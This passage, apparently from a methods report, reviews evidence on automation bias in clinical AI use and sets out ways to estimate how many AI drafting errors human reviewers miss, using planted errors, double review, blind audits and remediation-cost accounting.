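Sending reviewers the answers on which the versions disagree would work better but would still miss many errors. On 191 questions, all eight versions gave the same answer, and it differed from the human coders' answer. These were slightly more than half of the errors made by Yorke's main version.

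### Experiments with wrong AI advice

Researchers can measure how often people catch errors if they know in advance which outputs are wrong. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to use a standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves, and 12 of the 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, includes an automation-bias experiment in mammography among its nine main studies.

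When the AI's suggestion was right, the radiologists were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among very experienced ones, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*.

These figures may understate how often radiologists noticed that a suggestion was wrong, since some may have rejected it and then chosen a different wrong rating. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* uses a narrower measure for trainees in breast imaging who received deliberately wrong AI interpretations. It counts a response as automation bias only if it matches the AI's wrong answer. But that still includes trainees who would have made the same mistake alone. A fairer measure subtracts them:

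effect of wrong advice = share giving the AI's wrong answer with the advice − share giving it without

Measuring how much AI errors mislead reviewers requires people to judge the same cases without AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers each look at 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked false alarms, such as a harmless variation in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the lack of any drop among very experienced readers may be partly luck.

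*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, but incorrect advice lowered accuracy well below the level achieved without AI.

The simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which all but one physician "sent" at least one faulty reply, is the experiment closest to the invented office's work. It involved 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They received 18 patient messages with AI drafts, and 4 of the drafts (22%) contained errors. The researchers then checked whether the physicians' edits had removed the errors.

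According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. That is a success rate of 25% to 35%, about half the office's catch rate. The physicians were reviewing the kind of message they answer every day, so this result is harder to dismiss than one from an unfamiliar task. But 20 physicians and four errors are too few to establish a typical catch rate for this work.

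In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI training protects doctors from relying too much on AI. All the doctors had received this training and could choose whether to use the AI's advice. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive advice with or without errors. The model was ChatGPT-4o, according to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025).

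Doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9%, and those whose advice included errors scored 14 percentage points lower, according to Patel, who writes the newsletter *AI-Rx*. The gap was 18.3 points for the diagnosis they considered most likely. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measured the effect of errors in that advice, not a reduction "from AI exposure", as Patel calls it. The trial showed that trained doctors are still vulnerable, but it doesn't support Patel's conclusion that education isn't the problem, because it had no untrained doctors to compare them with.

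A more recent trial used ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 AI-trained physicians to test a nudge against automation bias. Sheikh and Alizai, who took part in the research, describe the aim as trust calibration, or giving a recommendation as much scrutiny as its accuracy warrants. In signal detection theory, this means raising doctors' sensitivity, their ability to tell good advice from bad. A nudge that made them equally suspicious of both would only shift their criterion, the threshold at which they reject advice.

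### The effect of explanations

Explanations might help reviewers find mistakes, but they can also make reviewers overconfident. Liu and colleagues report that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* finds similarly inconsistent effects from training reviewers and showing them confidence scores.

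The format of an AI's explanation may affect how often reviewers catch its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists in the US to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer, with its mistakes left in, as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

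| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's main diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists agreed when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists agreed when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Gain in radiologists' accuracy over no AI, in percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |

The ranges arise because results depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was right or wrong. Only the 12.2-point gain is too large to attribute to chance.

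Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the bare diagnosis. Radiologists rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, and about as many when they saw almost none. Those who saw the reasoning did better partly because they accepted more of the correct diagnoses, and partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned in steps.

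The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from GPT-4's accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. They found no significant advantage when they included only patients for whom GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, but this excluded the cases in which the format made the most difference.

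Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses usually accepted the top one even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so people stop considering what might be missing from it. The radiologists found the formats about equally helpful, so an organisation that asked staff which format to use could easily choose the list.

However, only five, seven and four of the 20 diagnoses were wrong in the three formats, and the errors weren't always for the same patients. Agreement with a wrong diagnosis also doesn't prove that a radiologist followed GPT-4, since some would have reached the same diagnosis alone.

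In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 doctors each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases before seeing any AI output. They answered again after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. Less experienced doctors improved, while specialists gained little. When the correct disease wasn't among the ten suggestions, doctors often failed to improve and some got worse, so answering first didn't fully protect them from the AI's errors.

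Researchers disagree about when reviewers should see the AI's answer. Sánchez recommends that clinicians form their own hypotheses first and then investigate any disagreement with the AI. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them early, but hardly helped once doctors had formed a hypothesis. Reviewers may benefit most from an early suggestion when the AI is right, and from forming their own judgement first when it is wrong. If so, the better order depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious its errors are.

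### When review removes most errors

Reviewers do much better in some settings. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that human review of notes produced by speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is a net reduction of 88%, more than twice the office's 41%.

Speech recognition errors are often easier to see than errors in notes written by a language model, because those notes read fluently even when they are wrong. In a test on dental records, one speech recognition system changed an instruction to wear a facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. An orthodontist would probably notice this at once.

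Access to the source also matters. A clinician who has just dictated a note knows what it should contain and may be able to replay the recording. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had the image, but they had to interpret it, and they were offered advice because that is difficult. Liu and colleagues note that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

Checking a draft against its source takes time. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues describe, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note, 50% longer than the office's reviewers spend reading a letter. People correcting speech recognition also have reason to expect mistakes, whereas 19 of every 20 drafts in the office are fine. These differences plausibly explain much of the gap, but we can't tell how much each contributes by comparing separate studies.

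A large trial in routine care also had better results than the laboratory experiments. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Counting cancers found between screening rounds, AI-supported reading caught 80.5% of cancers and standard reading caught 73.8%, with a false alarm rate of 1.5% in both groups. Sensitivity in the signal detection sense was therefore about 3.0 with AI support and 2.8 without it, so the extra cancers didn't come merely from flagging more women.

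But MASAI measured how many cancers the radiologists caught, not how many AI errors they caught. If the AI made few errors, the radiologists could have accepted most of them and still done better overall.

### Omissions and false statements

An AI draft can contain a false statement or leave out something important. Suppose the reply to the patient with kidney disease correctly tells her to avoid ibuprofen but doesn't mention the blood test. Every sentence in the reply is true, so a reviewer could check each one against her record and still approve the draft without noticing the omission.

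O'Kane and colleagues report that omissions account for most errors in AI-drafted consultation notes. The AI left out 3.45% of the transcript sentences that mattered for the note, while 1.47% of the sentences it wrote were hallucinations, with no basis in the source. Reviewers rated 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions as major, meaning serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

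The two rates have different denominators, which makes omissions look less important than they are. Suppose a consultation has 150 sentences in its transcript and 40 in the note. At these rates, the note would have on average about 5 omissions (0.9 major) and 0.6 hallucinations (0.3 major). Major omissions would be about three times as common as major hallucinations, even though a single hallucination is more likely to be major than a single omission.

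Omissions may also be harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. Sánchez reports that doctors' accuracy fell sharply both when an AI system missed a cancer and when it made a wrong suggestion. To find an omission, a reviewer has to check the draft item by item against the source or a list of what a good output should contain. This takes longer than reading the draft for anything that looks wrong.

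Sometimes an AI draft omits a question rather than a fact from the record. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real messages found that AI replies to patients often skipped follow-up questions. If a patient writes that she feels dizzy, the most important sentence in the reply may be a question about when the dizziness started. A reviewer with only the draft and the record could easily fail to notice that this question is missing.

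A test whose only errors are false statements will therefore probably overstate the catch rate for real drafts. Organisations should calculate separate catch rates for omissions and false statements. O'Kane and colleagues report that AI was less likely than clinicians to leave things out of a note, but more likely to invent things.

### Serious errors and failed repairs

A misspelt name and a wrong dose count equally toward the catch rate. Suppose 50 of the office's 500 defective drafts could seriously harm a patient. Reviewers would have a catch rate of 60% if they caught 45 of these (90%) and 255 of the others, but also if they caught only 10 of these (20%) and 290 of the others.

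Serious errors can be common enough to measure separately. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which GPT-4 answered 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7% of its drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. An organisation should at least report the catch rate for serious errors next to the overall rate, even before it puts a cost on either.

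Detecting an error doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will correct it. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, a radiologist who rejected a wrong diagnosis might have replaced it with another wrong one. Biro and colleagues' physicians could have noticed a problem and edited the draft without removing the error. The office's reviewers repair every error they catch, but in general:

share of defective outputs repaired = coverage × catch rate × share of caught errors repaired correctly

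With 70% coverage, a 60% catch rate and correct repairs in 90% of cases, the checkpoint would repair 38% of defective outputs. Each of these rates needs a different remedy. Low coverage requires a change to the software that selects outputs for review, while poor repairs might require more time or a specialist's help. Scoring only the final version in an experiment doesn't distinguish missed errors from failed repairs, so reviewers should mark what they think is wrong before they change it.

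### From experiments to daily work

These experiments show that skilled people often accept wrong AI outputs. They are much less useful for predicting the catch rate at a particular checkpoint, partly because they include so many AI errors. The AI was wrong in 30% of the cases in the mammography experiment and 22% in Biro and colleagues' simulation, compared with 5% in the office. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), a Swedish study of radiologists, used a set of mammograms in which half showed cancer, whereas the MASAI trial found cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women. People may look less carefully when errors are rare, in which case these experiments overstate the catch rate.

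Other features of these studies could make them underestimate how often reviewers catch errors. A doctor who answers messages from invented patients can't draw on years of knowing them, or phone them if something seems odd. The doctor may also be less careful because no patient will suffer if an error is missed. Researchers also choose how obvious the errors are, and can produce almost any catch rate by making them blatant or subtle.

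Most simulations also give everyone a draft and assume they will use it, but clinicians in real hospitals often ignore AI drafts. In the live trials Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians typically used 12% to 20% of drafts, though one trial later reached 35.8%. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports 19.4% for 75 professionals in New York. If the office's staff could ignore drafts and used 19.4% of them regardless of quality, they would use only 97 of the 500 defective drafts. Even reviewers who caught just 30% of errors would let through 68 of those drafts, compared with 200 now.

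Reviewers would deserve little credit for a low error count if they avoided most of the AI's errors by doing the work themselves. The count would also rise if better drafts persuaded staff to use more of them. At 80% use, 400 defective drafts would be in use, and the same reviewers would let through 280. An organisation should therefore calculate the catch rate only for drafts that staff used, and record separately how many they ignored.

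## Estimating the errors nobody caught

Researchers could calculate catch rates in the experiments on wrong AI advice because they knew which outputs were wrong, but a working office doesn't know this. If an expert rechecked the 490 drafts that the invented office's reviewers flagged, the office would learn that 300 were defective. It still couldn't calculate the catch rate, because the 200 escaped errors look the same in its log as the 9,310 sound drafts. The 300 it caught could be 97% of 310 errors or 10% of 3,000. Complaints don't reveal the total either, since a patient who gets a wrong reply may never find out.

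The office can estimate how many defective drafts reviewers missed by planting known errors in the queue, having two people review the same drafts, or auditing a sample of the drafts that reviewers approved. All three methods depend on the expert's recheck of the flagged drafts. If the office skipped the recheck and treated all 490 flags as correct, it would divide 490 by a catch rate of 60% and estimate that the AI had produced 817 defective drafts.

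### Planted errors

A planted error is a known defect that somebody puts into the review queue on purpose. The office could proceed like this:

1. Collect defects that reviewers, auditors or patients have found before, and copy them into new drafts in roughly the proportions in which they occur, omissions included.
2. Have a second expert confirm that each draft contains the intended defect and no other.
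3. Add the drafts to the queue at random times, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest.
4. Withdraw each one as soon as the reviewer has decided, before anything goes out.
5. Count a catch only if the reviewer flagged the planted defect, not something else in the draft.

Suppose the office plants 100 errors and reviewers catch 60. Then:

estimated defective drafts = real errors caught × planted errors ÷ planted errors caught = 300 × 100 ÷ 60 = 500

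That gives 200 escaped errors, which is correct. But the reviewers might have been lucky or unlucky with these 100 drafts. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 50% to 69%, so the number of escaped errors could be from about 135 to 300. Halving the width of the confidence interval would take about 400 planted errors.

More planting won't help if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones:

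| Planted errors caught, out of 100 | Estimated defective drafts | Estimated escaped errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 500 | 200 |
| 70 | 429 | 129 |
| 80 | 375 | 75 |
| 90 | 333 | 33 |

Suppose reviewers catch 300 real errors. If they catch 80% of the planted errors but only 60% of the real ones, the office will estimate that 75 real errors escaped when 200 did. This mistake is likely because people who invent errors tend to choose ones they would recognise, whereas the AI's most dangerous errors look right. Planting copies of real errors is better, but the office can copy only errors that somebody noticed.

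Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a ratio that would reveal the mismatch. The paper is about software that AI models write, defend and test, but the same calculation works for letters:

coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the AI's own errors ÷ miss rate on errors planted independently

Here the ratio is 40% ÷ 20% = 2, so reviewers miss the AI's errors twice as often as the planted ones. Ghanem would take this as a sign that the reviewers share the AI's blind spots, perhaps because they read its answer before forming their own. It could equally mean that the planted errors were crude. The office would also need an audit to measure the miss rate for the AI's errors. Ghanem reports no experiment that tests the ratio.

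### Two independent reviewers

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and checking what share of a second catch is marked. The same method, capture-recapture, works for errors. Two reviewers read the same drafts without seeing each other's decisions, and the errors the first reviewer catches serve as the marked fish.

Suppose each reviewer catches 300 errors, and 180 of these are the same. The second reviewer has caught 180 of the first reviewer's 300, or 60%. If the second reviewer catches 60% of all errors, then the total is:

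estimated defective drafts = 300 × 300 ÷ 180 = 500

Between them the reviewers have found 420 different errors, which leaves 80 that both missed.

A second review of every draft would take another 500 hours a month. The office could instead review a random sample of 1,000 drafts a second time, which would take 50 hours. Each reviewer would catch about 30 of the 50 defective drafts in the sample, including about 18 that both caught. Chance alone could make the estimated number of defective drafts too high or too low by about 9.

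Because this method uses real errors, nobody has to make up realistic ones. But it assumes that an error one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other. If both tend to miss the same errors, they might catch 240 of the same errors, and the estimate would fall to 300 × 300 ÷ 240 = 375. The office would think that both had missed only 15 errors, when the true number was 140. The usual formula for the margin of error would also give a narrower range than before, making the estimate look more precise even though it was less accurate.

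Reviewers can miss the same errors without talking to each other. Suppose 250 of the 500 errors are easy and 250 are hard, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each reviewer still catches 300, but about 225 of those are errors the other also caught, so the estimate is 400 instead of 500. Ghanem traces this point to 1980s work on software reliability, which showed that programs written by separate teams fail on the same inputs because some inputs are hard for everyone.

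People searching pictures similarly miss clearly visible targets almost at random but miss hard-to-see ones more consistently, according to *Errors in visual search*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an earlier experiment in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets. The estimate from two similar reviewers is therefore best treated as a minimum. If one reviewer instead concentrates on doses and the other on omissions, they will catch few of the same errors and the estimate will be too high.

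The second reviewer doesn't have to be as thorough as the first. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, people who inspected images second spent 7.0 seconds on each, compared with 8.9 seconds for those who inspected first. If a hasty second reviewer caught only 100 errors, and the first had caught 60 of those, the estimate would be 300 × 100 ÷ 60, which is still 500. The estimate does depend on those 100 errors being typical of all the errors.

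Using a second AI model as the cheap reviewer would make the estimated total too low if the model catches mainly obvious errors, which people catch too. A model similar to the one that wrote the drafts is a particularly poor choice. Ghanem cites research showing that AI judges favour models that resemble them, and that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable.

### Blind audits of approved drafts

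The most direct method is a blind expert audit of a random sample of the 9,510 drafts that reviewers approved. Mixing in a few flagged drafts in their original form keeps the expert from assuming that every draft passed.

The 200 escaped errors are 2.1% of the approved drafts, so an audit of 300 should find about six. Finding six would give an estimate of 190 escaped errors among all approved drafts. But the error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9% to 4.3%, which would mean roughly 90 to 410 escaped errors and a catch rate between 42% and 78%. The office would have to audit more than 2,000 drafts to estimate the number of escaped errors to within 50. Auditing takes a lot of work because nearly all the drafts it covers are fine.

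Even a few mistakes by the expert auditor can distort the estimate of escaped errors. If the auditor wrongly calls 2% of sound drafts defective, as the reviewers do, that adds about six false findings to the six real ones and doubles the estimate. A second expert should therefore confirm each defect before it is counted. If the auditor misses errors, the estimate will be too low, and confirming the findings won't correct that.

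Even a small audit is a useful check on an estimate based on planted errors. If reviewers caught 80% of the planted errors and the same rate held for real ones, the office would expect about 75 escaped errors, or two or three in a sample of 300. There would be only about a 1 in 28 chance of finding six or more in that sample, so an audit that found that many would give the office good reason to suspect that its planted errors were too easy to catch.

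### When an audit finds nothing

A clean audit doesn't prove that no errors escaped. If a share *p* of the drafts is defective, the chance that *n* randomly chosen drafts are all sound is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean sample is approximately:

*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

After finding no errors in 300 drafts, the office can use the rule of three to say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% (3/300). That still allows for as many as 95 missed errors among the 9,510 approvals.

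Lijo uses the rule to work out when skipping review of an AI's output entirely would be justified. In the example where an uncaught error takes up ten hours, the AI's error rate would have to be below about 0.85%. To establish this with 95% confidence, experts would have to audit 352 unreviewed AI drafts and find no defects. If they found one, they would need to audit about 560 drafts in total. A vendor's benchmark score can't replace this audit, because the error rate that matters is the one for this kind of task.

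The same arithmetic applies to planted errors. If the office plants ten potentially fatal errors and reviewers catch all ten, the true catch rate for such errors could still be as low as 74%.

### Errors that share a cause

A person who drafts letters will make scattered mistakes, because they are tired one day and rushed another. An AI system is more likely to repeat a mistake whenever the same circumstances arise. If it has the wrong dose limit for a drug in kidney patients, the mistake may turn up in every letter about that drug.

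Studies of AI-written code provide some evidence of this. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine AI models, which made broadly the same coding errors. Ghanem also describes an experiment in which coding agents running 23 models produced 48 versions of a program from one specification. Many versions failed on the same inputs, mostly where the specification was hard or ambiguous.

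An audit can give a badly wrong error rate if the errors are clustered. Suppose a faulty update causes all 200 of the office's escaped errors on two of the month's 20 working days. An auditor who checks 300 drafts from a single day has a 90% chance of choosing a day with no errors. Using the rule of three, the auditor would then estimate an error rate below 1%, although the rate is 2.1% for the month and about 21% on the two bad days.

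A random sample from the whole month avoids this problem. It should still contain about six errors, however tightly they cluster. But the result applies only to that month, and next month's update may introduce a mistake that no earlier draft contained. The office should audit again whenever the model, its instructions or the kinds of message it handles change.

Clusters also make errors easier to find once somebody has spotted the first. If an auditor finds a wrong dose for one kidney patient, the office can search for every other letter about the same drug. It should correct the errors this search finds but leave them out of the estimate, because they weren't part of the random sample. Planted defects should be varied, because a hundred copies of the same wrong dose would measure only how often reviewers notice that dose.

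### Rare errors

A catch rate can also go out of date if the AI improves and its errors become rarer. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

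Training doesn't prevent people from missing more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested newly trained luggage screeners. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, explains that banned objects were rare in the first three sets of images, common in the fourth, and rare again in the last. The screeners did better on the fourth set than on the first three, and the improvement lasted through the final set.

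The rarity of each kind of target matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looking for 78 illegal items found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers might therefore keep catching common slips but miss a dangerous drug interaction that comes up twice a year. Players may also have known the common items better because they had seen them more often.

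Researchers have several explanations for why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses to lapses of attention. People may also give up a search sooner, or demand stronger evidence before they report a target. Some misses are hasty button presses. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that misses of rare targets could be easy to reduce. Chen and Howe add that the chance to correct a response helps in simple searches but not in harder ones. An undo button is easy enough to add that it is worth having, but it won't help a reviewer who never saw the mistake.

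The explanation matters because a lower catch rate isn't always a bad sign. At an AI error rate of 1%, reviewers who worked as before would send out 139 wrong drafts a month. If they became more reluctant to flag, so that they caught 39% of errors and flagged only 0.5% of sound drafts, they would miss 61 errors and introduce about 25 into sound drafts, for a total of 86. If they caught 39% because they were paying less attention, and still flagged 2% of sound drafts, the total would be 160. The office therefore has to track false alarms as well as catches.

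All this evidence comes from people searching pictures. A reviewer reading a letter has to understand sentences and compare them with a record, so the effect could be much larger or smaller.

### Fatigue and loss of skill

Reviewers' attention may also fall during a shift. In the experiment on successive inspectors, participants generally spent less time on each image as the session went on. They may have become more efficient, but the office could check whether its own reviewers get worse by recording when in a shift they miss planted errors. If they catch 70% in the morning and 50% in the afternoon, the average of 60% would not show the afternoon drop, which a change of rota might fix.

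Volume may matter as much as time. Ghanem predicts that people who have to approve a great many actions one by one will catch fewer errors than they would by carefully auditing a sample. This is a hypothesis, and Ghanem describes the result that would refute it.

Reviewers may also lose their skill at finding errors over months or years. Ghanem cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's point from the 1980s that the more reliable an automated system is, the less practice people get at the job they must do when it fails. Someone in the office who has approved drafts for two years may be slower to notice that a reply should have asked about kidney disease. Ghanem recommends scheduling regular practice without AI and testing how many planted faults people can find unaided. If a reviewer's unaided score holds steady while their catch rate at the checkpoint falls, the problem is probably attention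 or workload. If both fall, training is more likely to help.

The office would see these trends more clearly by comparing quarters than by comparing months. With 100 planted errors a month, the measured catch rate could easily drop from 60% to 50% by chance. Only a fall of about 14 percentage points or more from one month to the next would be hard to put down to chance.

### Threat images in airport screening

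Airports have long planted errors to test their screeners. While a screener looks at an X-ray of a real bag, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb. If the screener flags the threat, the software immediately reveals that it was a test. This practice, called threat image projection, is compulsory in many countries. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who catch too few of the images must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

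The fake threats are often unconvincing. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from one European airport. After a correction for the extra missed images in the sample, 34% counted as unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was in an implausible hiding place, such as on top of a small purse. Threats among loose items in a tray were unrealistic much more often (65%) than threats inside bags (8%).

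Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real threats they would catch, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. The two figures come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much easier projected threats are to spot, but it is a good reason not to claim that screeners catch 88% of real weapons.

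Projected threats are more useful for comparing screeners. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that screeners who catch more of them also do better in a certification test. The office could likewise use planted errors to compare two screen layouts, even if the errors were too easy, as long as they were equally difficult under both layouts.

It is less clear whether the practice makes screeners better at finding real threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system and screeners found the work more engaging. But the performance data are classified, so outside researchers can't easily tell which versions of the system work best.

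### How planting changes the review

Planted errors make errors seem more common, which may change how people review. Becker and colleagues tested this with students who searched displays for a letter T among Ls, or for a T or an O among Ls and Qs. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a target, and in most versions of the experiment they told participants afterwards where it was. With the extra displays, participants found more of the targets in the ordinary ones, with almost no increase in false alarms.

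When every planted target was of one kind, participants got no better at finding the other kind. In a version where 80% of the planted targets were of one kind, participants found 78.9% of the ordinary targets of that kind, up from 70.5%. For the other kind, the share rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance.

Becker and colleagues tracked eye movements to find out why. Participants looked first at items that resembled the target the researchers had planted most often, but they didn't look at more items before giving up. Feedback wasn't essential for the improvement, so people seem to have improved mainly because they came to expect that target.

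If this holds for text, planting errors that are mostly wrong numbers would make reviewers better at catching wrong numbers but not omissions, and the office would overestimate its catch rate. Becker and colleagues caution that their letters were very simple, and that planting items from a broad category might help people find other items in that category.

Chen and Howe got a less encouraging result when they compared planting with double reading, in which two people examine each image, as in Australian breast screening. Their participants searched for letters in one experiment and for blurred discs resembling tumours in another. In the planting condition, only one person read each image, and participants used the time saved to read extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the plants, because the researchers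 assumed that a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists.

In the experiment with the blurred discs, planting raised both catches and false alarms. Participants had become more willing to report a tumour, but not clearly better at recognising one. Chen and Howe concluded that they couldn't recommend a clinical trial. However, they compared planting with using two readers and a third who settled disagreements, so planting might still help a single reviewer.

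A shift like this could do harm in the office if reviewers introduced more new errors than the extra ones they caught. The manager would see a higher catch rate and might think review had improved.

The change in behaviour also affects the measurement. With 100 planted errors, the share of defective drafts in the office's queue rises from 5% to 5.9%. If reviewers adjusted their checking time to match, as in Lijo's model, they would spend about 3.6 minutes on each draft and catch 66% of errors. That would be an improvement, but it would take about 100 more hours of reading a month, and the 66% wouldn't apply to months without planting. The distortion grows as the AI improves. At an error rate of 1%, the same 100 planted errors would double the share of defective drafts.

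An office that plants errors for one month and then stops may measure a high catch rate that soon falls. Chen and Howe note that in earlier experiments, the effect of a burst of frequent targets wore off after a few dozen trials. If the office plants errors at a low, steady rate all year, the catch rate it measures will be the one that applies to its patients.

### Objections to planting errors

Reviewers may resent planted errors because their employer is deliberately giving them bad work and recording who misses the errors. This could damage the trust that makes people willing to report their own mistakes. The office can reduce the deception by telling everyone that it plants errors, why it does so, and how it uses the results, while keeping only the timing and content secret. Chen and Howe's participants knew about the planted targets and still changed how they searched, so keeping the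 practice itself secret doesn't seem necessary.

Consequences for individuals are harder to defend. If the office's four reviewers share the 100 planted errors, each gets 25 a month. A reviewer who catches 15 has a measured catch rate of 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 41% to 77%. One month's results are not enough to justify disciplining someone. An airport has a stronger case for taking individual scores seriously, because a single missed bomb could kill everyone on a plane. Even there, the immediate consequence under the EU rules is retraining.

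Reviewers who feel trapped may also warn each other about the planted drafts. They could do so without breaking any rule, just by mentioning the odd letter on ibuprofen over lunch. Ghanem recommends treating collections of planted faults as sensitive and replacing them regularly, because anyone who learns their contents can prepare for the test. The office should also check the software for clues that identify planted drafts, such as arrival times that are always on the hour.

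A more serious objection is that a planted error could reach a patient. Airports avoid this risk because the planted gun exists only on the screen, but a letter with a planted fatal dose is a real letter that could be sent. At a catch rate of 60%, reviewers would approve 40 of the 100 planted errors, and the office would rely on step 4 of its procedure to stop all 40.

It can make that step safer by attaching the planted drafts to fictional patients with no working address, and by having the software block the drafts as soon as it creates them. Staff should first test the block with harmless drafts. Fictional patients make the test less realistic, however, because reviewers may notice that a patient has no history with the practice.

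Planting also takes time away from real patients, and the office has no hours to spare. Reading 100 extra drafts takes 5 hours, and reworking the 60 that reviewers flag takes another 10 if the software doesn't withdraw them first. The total is less than 3% of the office's 582 hours, not counting any change in how carefully people read.

An organisation shouldn't plant errors in live work unless it can guarantee that it will withdraw every one. A software team, for example, might have no reliable way to stop a faulty change from spreading once someone approves it. The team could plant errors in a separate practice queue, though people who know they are practising may check more carefully than usual. A blind audit avoids the risk of releasing planted errors, because the auditors look only for errors already in the work.

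## The cost of repairing errors

Once the invented office has estimated how many errors escape, it can work out whether catching more of them would be worth the reviewers' time. That depends on the remediation cost, which is the time and money people spend finding, correcting and compensating for an error.

Suppose the office tells the patient with kidney disease that ibuprofen is safe for her, and a pharmacist spots the mistake when she tries to buy some. Putting it right might take five hours:

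| Part of the cost | What happens | Minutes | Who spends the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | The pharmacist queries the advice and a receptionist traces the reply | 40 | Pharmacy and front desk |
| Correcting | A doctor rereads the record, phones the patient and writes to her again | 50 | Doctor |
| Repeating work | The patient needs an extra blood test and appointment | 110 | Laboratory and clinic |
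| Compensating | A manager answers her complaint and refunds her bus fares | 40 | Complaints team |
| The patient's own time | She makes calls, travels and waits | 60 | Patient |
| **Total** | | **300** | |

None of these people wrote or approved the reply. The office's log would show that the draft took 3 minutes to review, and the manager might never hear about the other 300 minutes.

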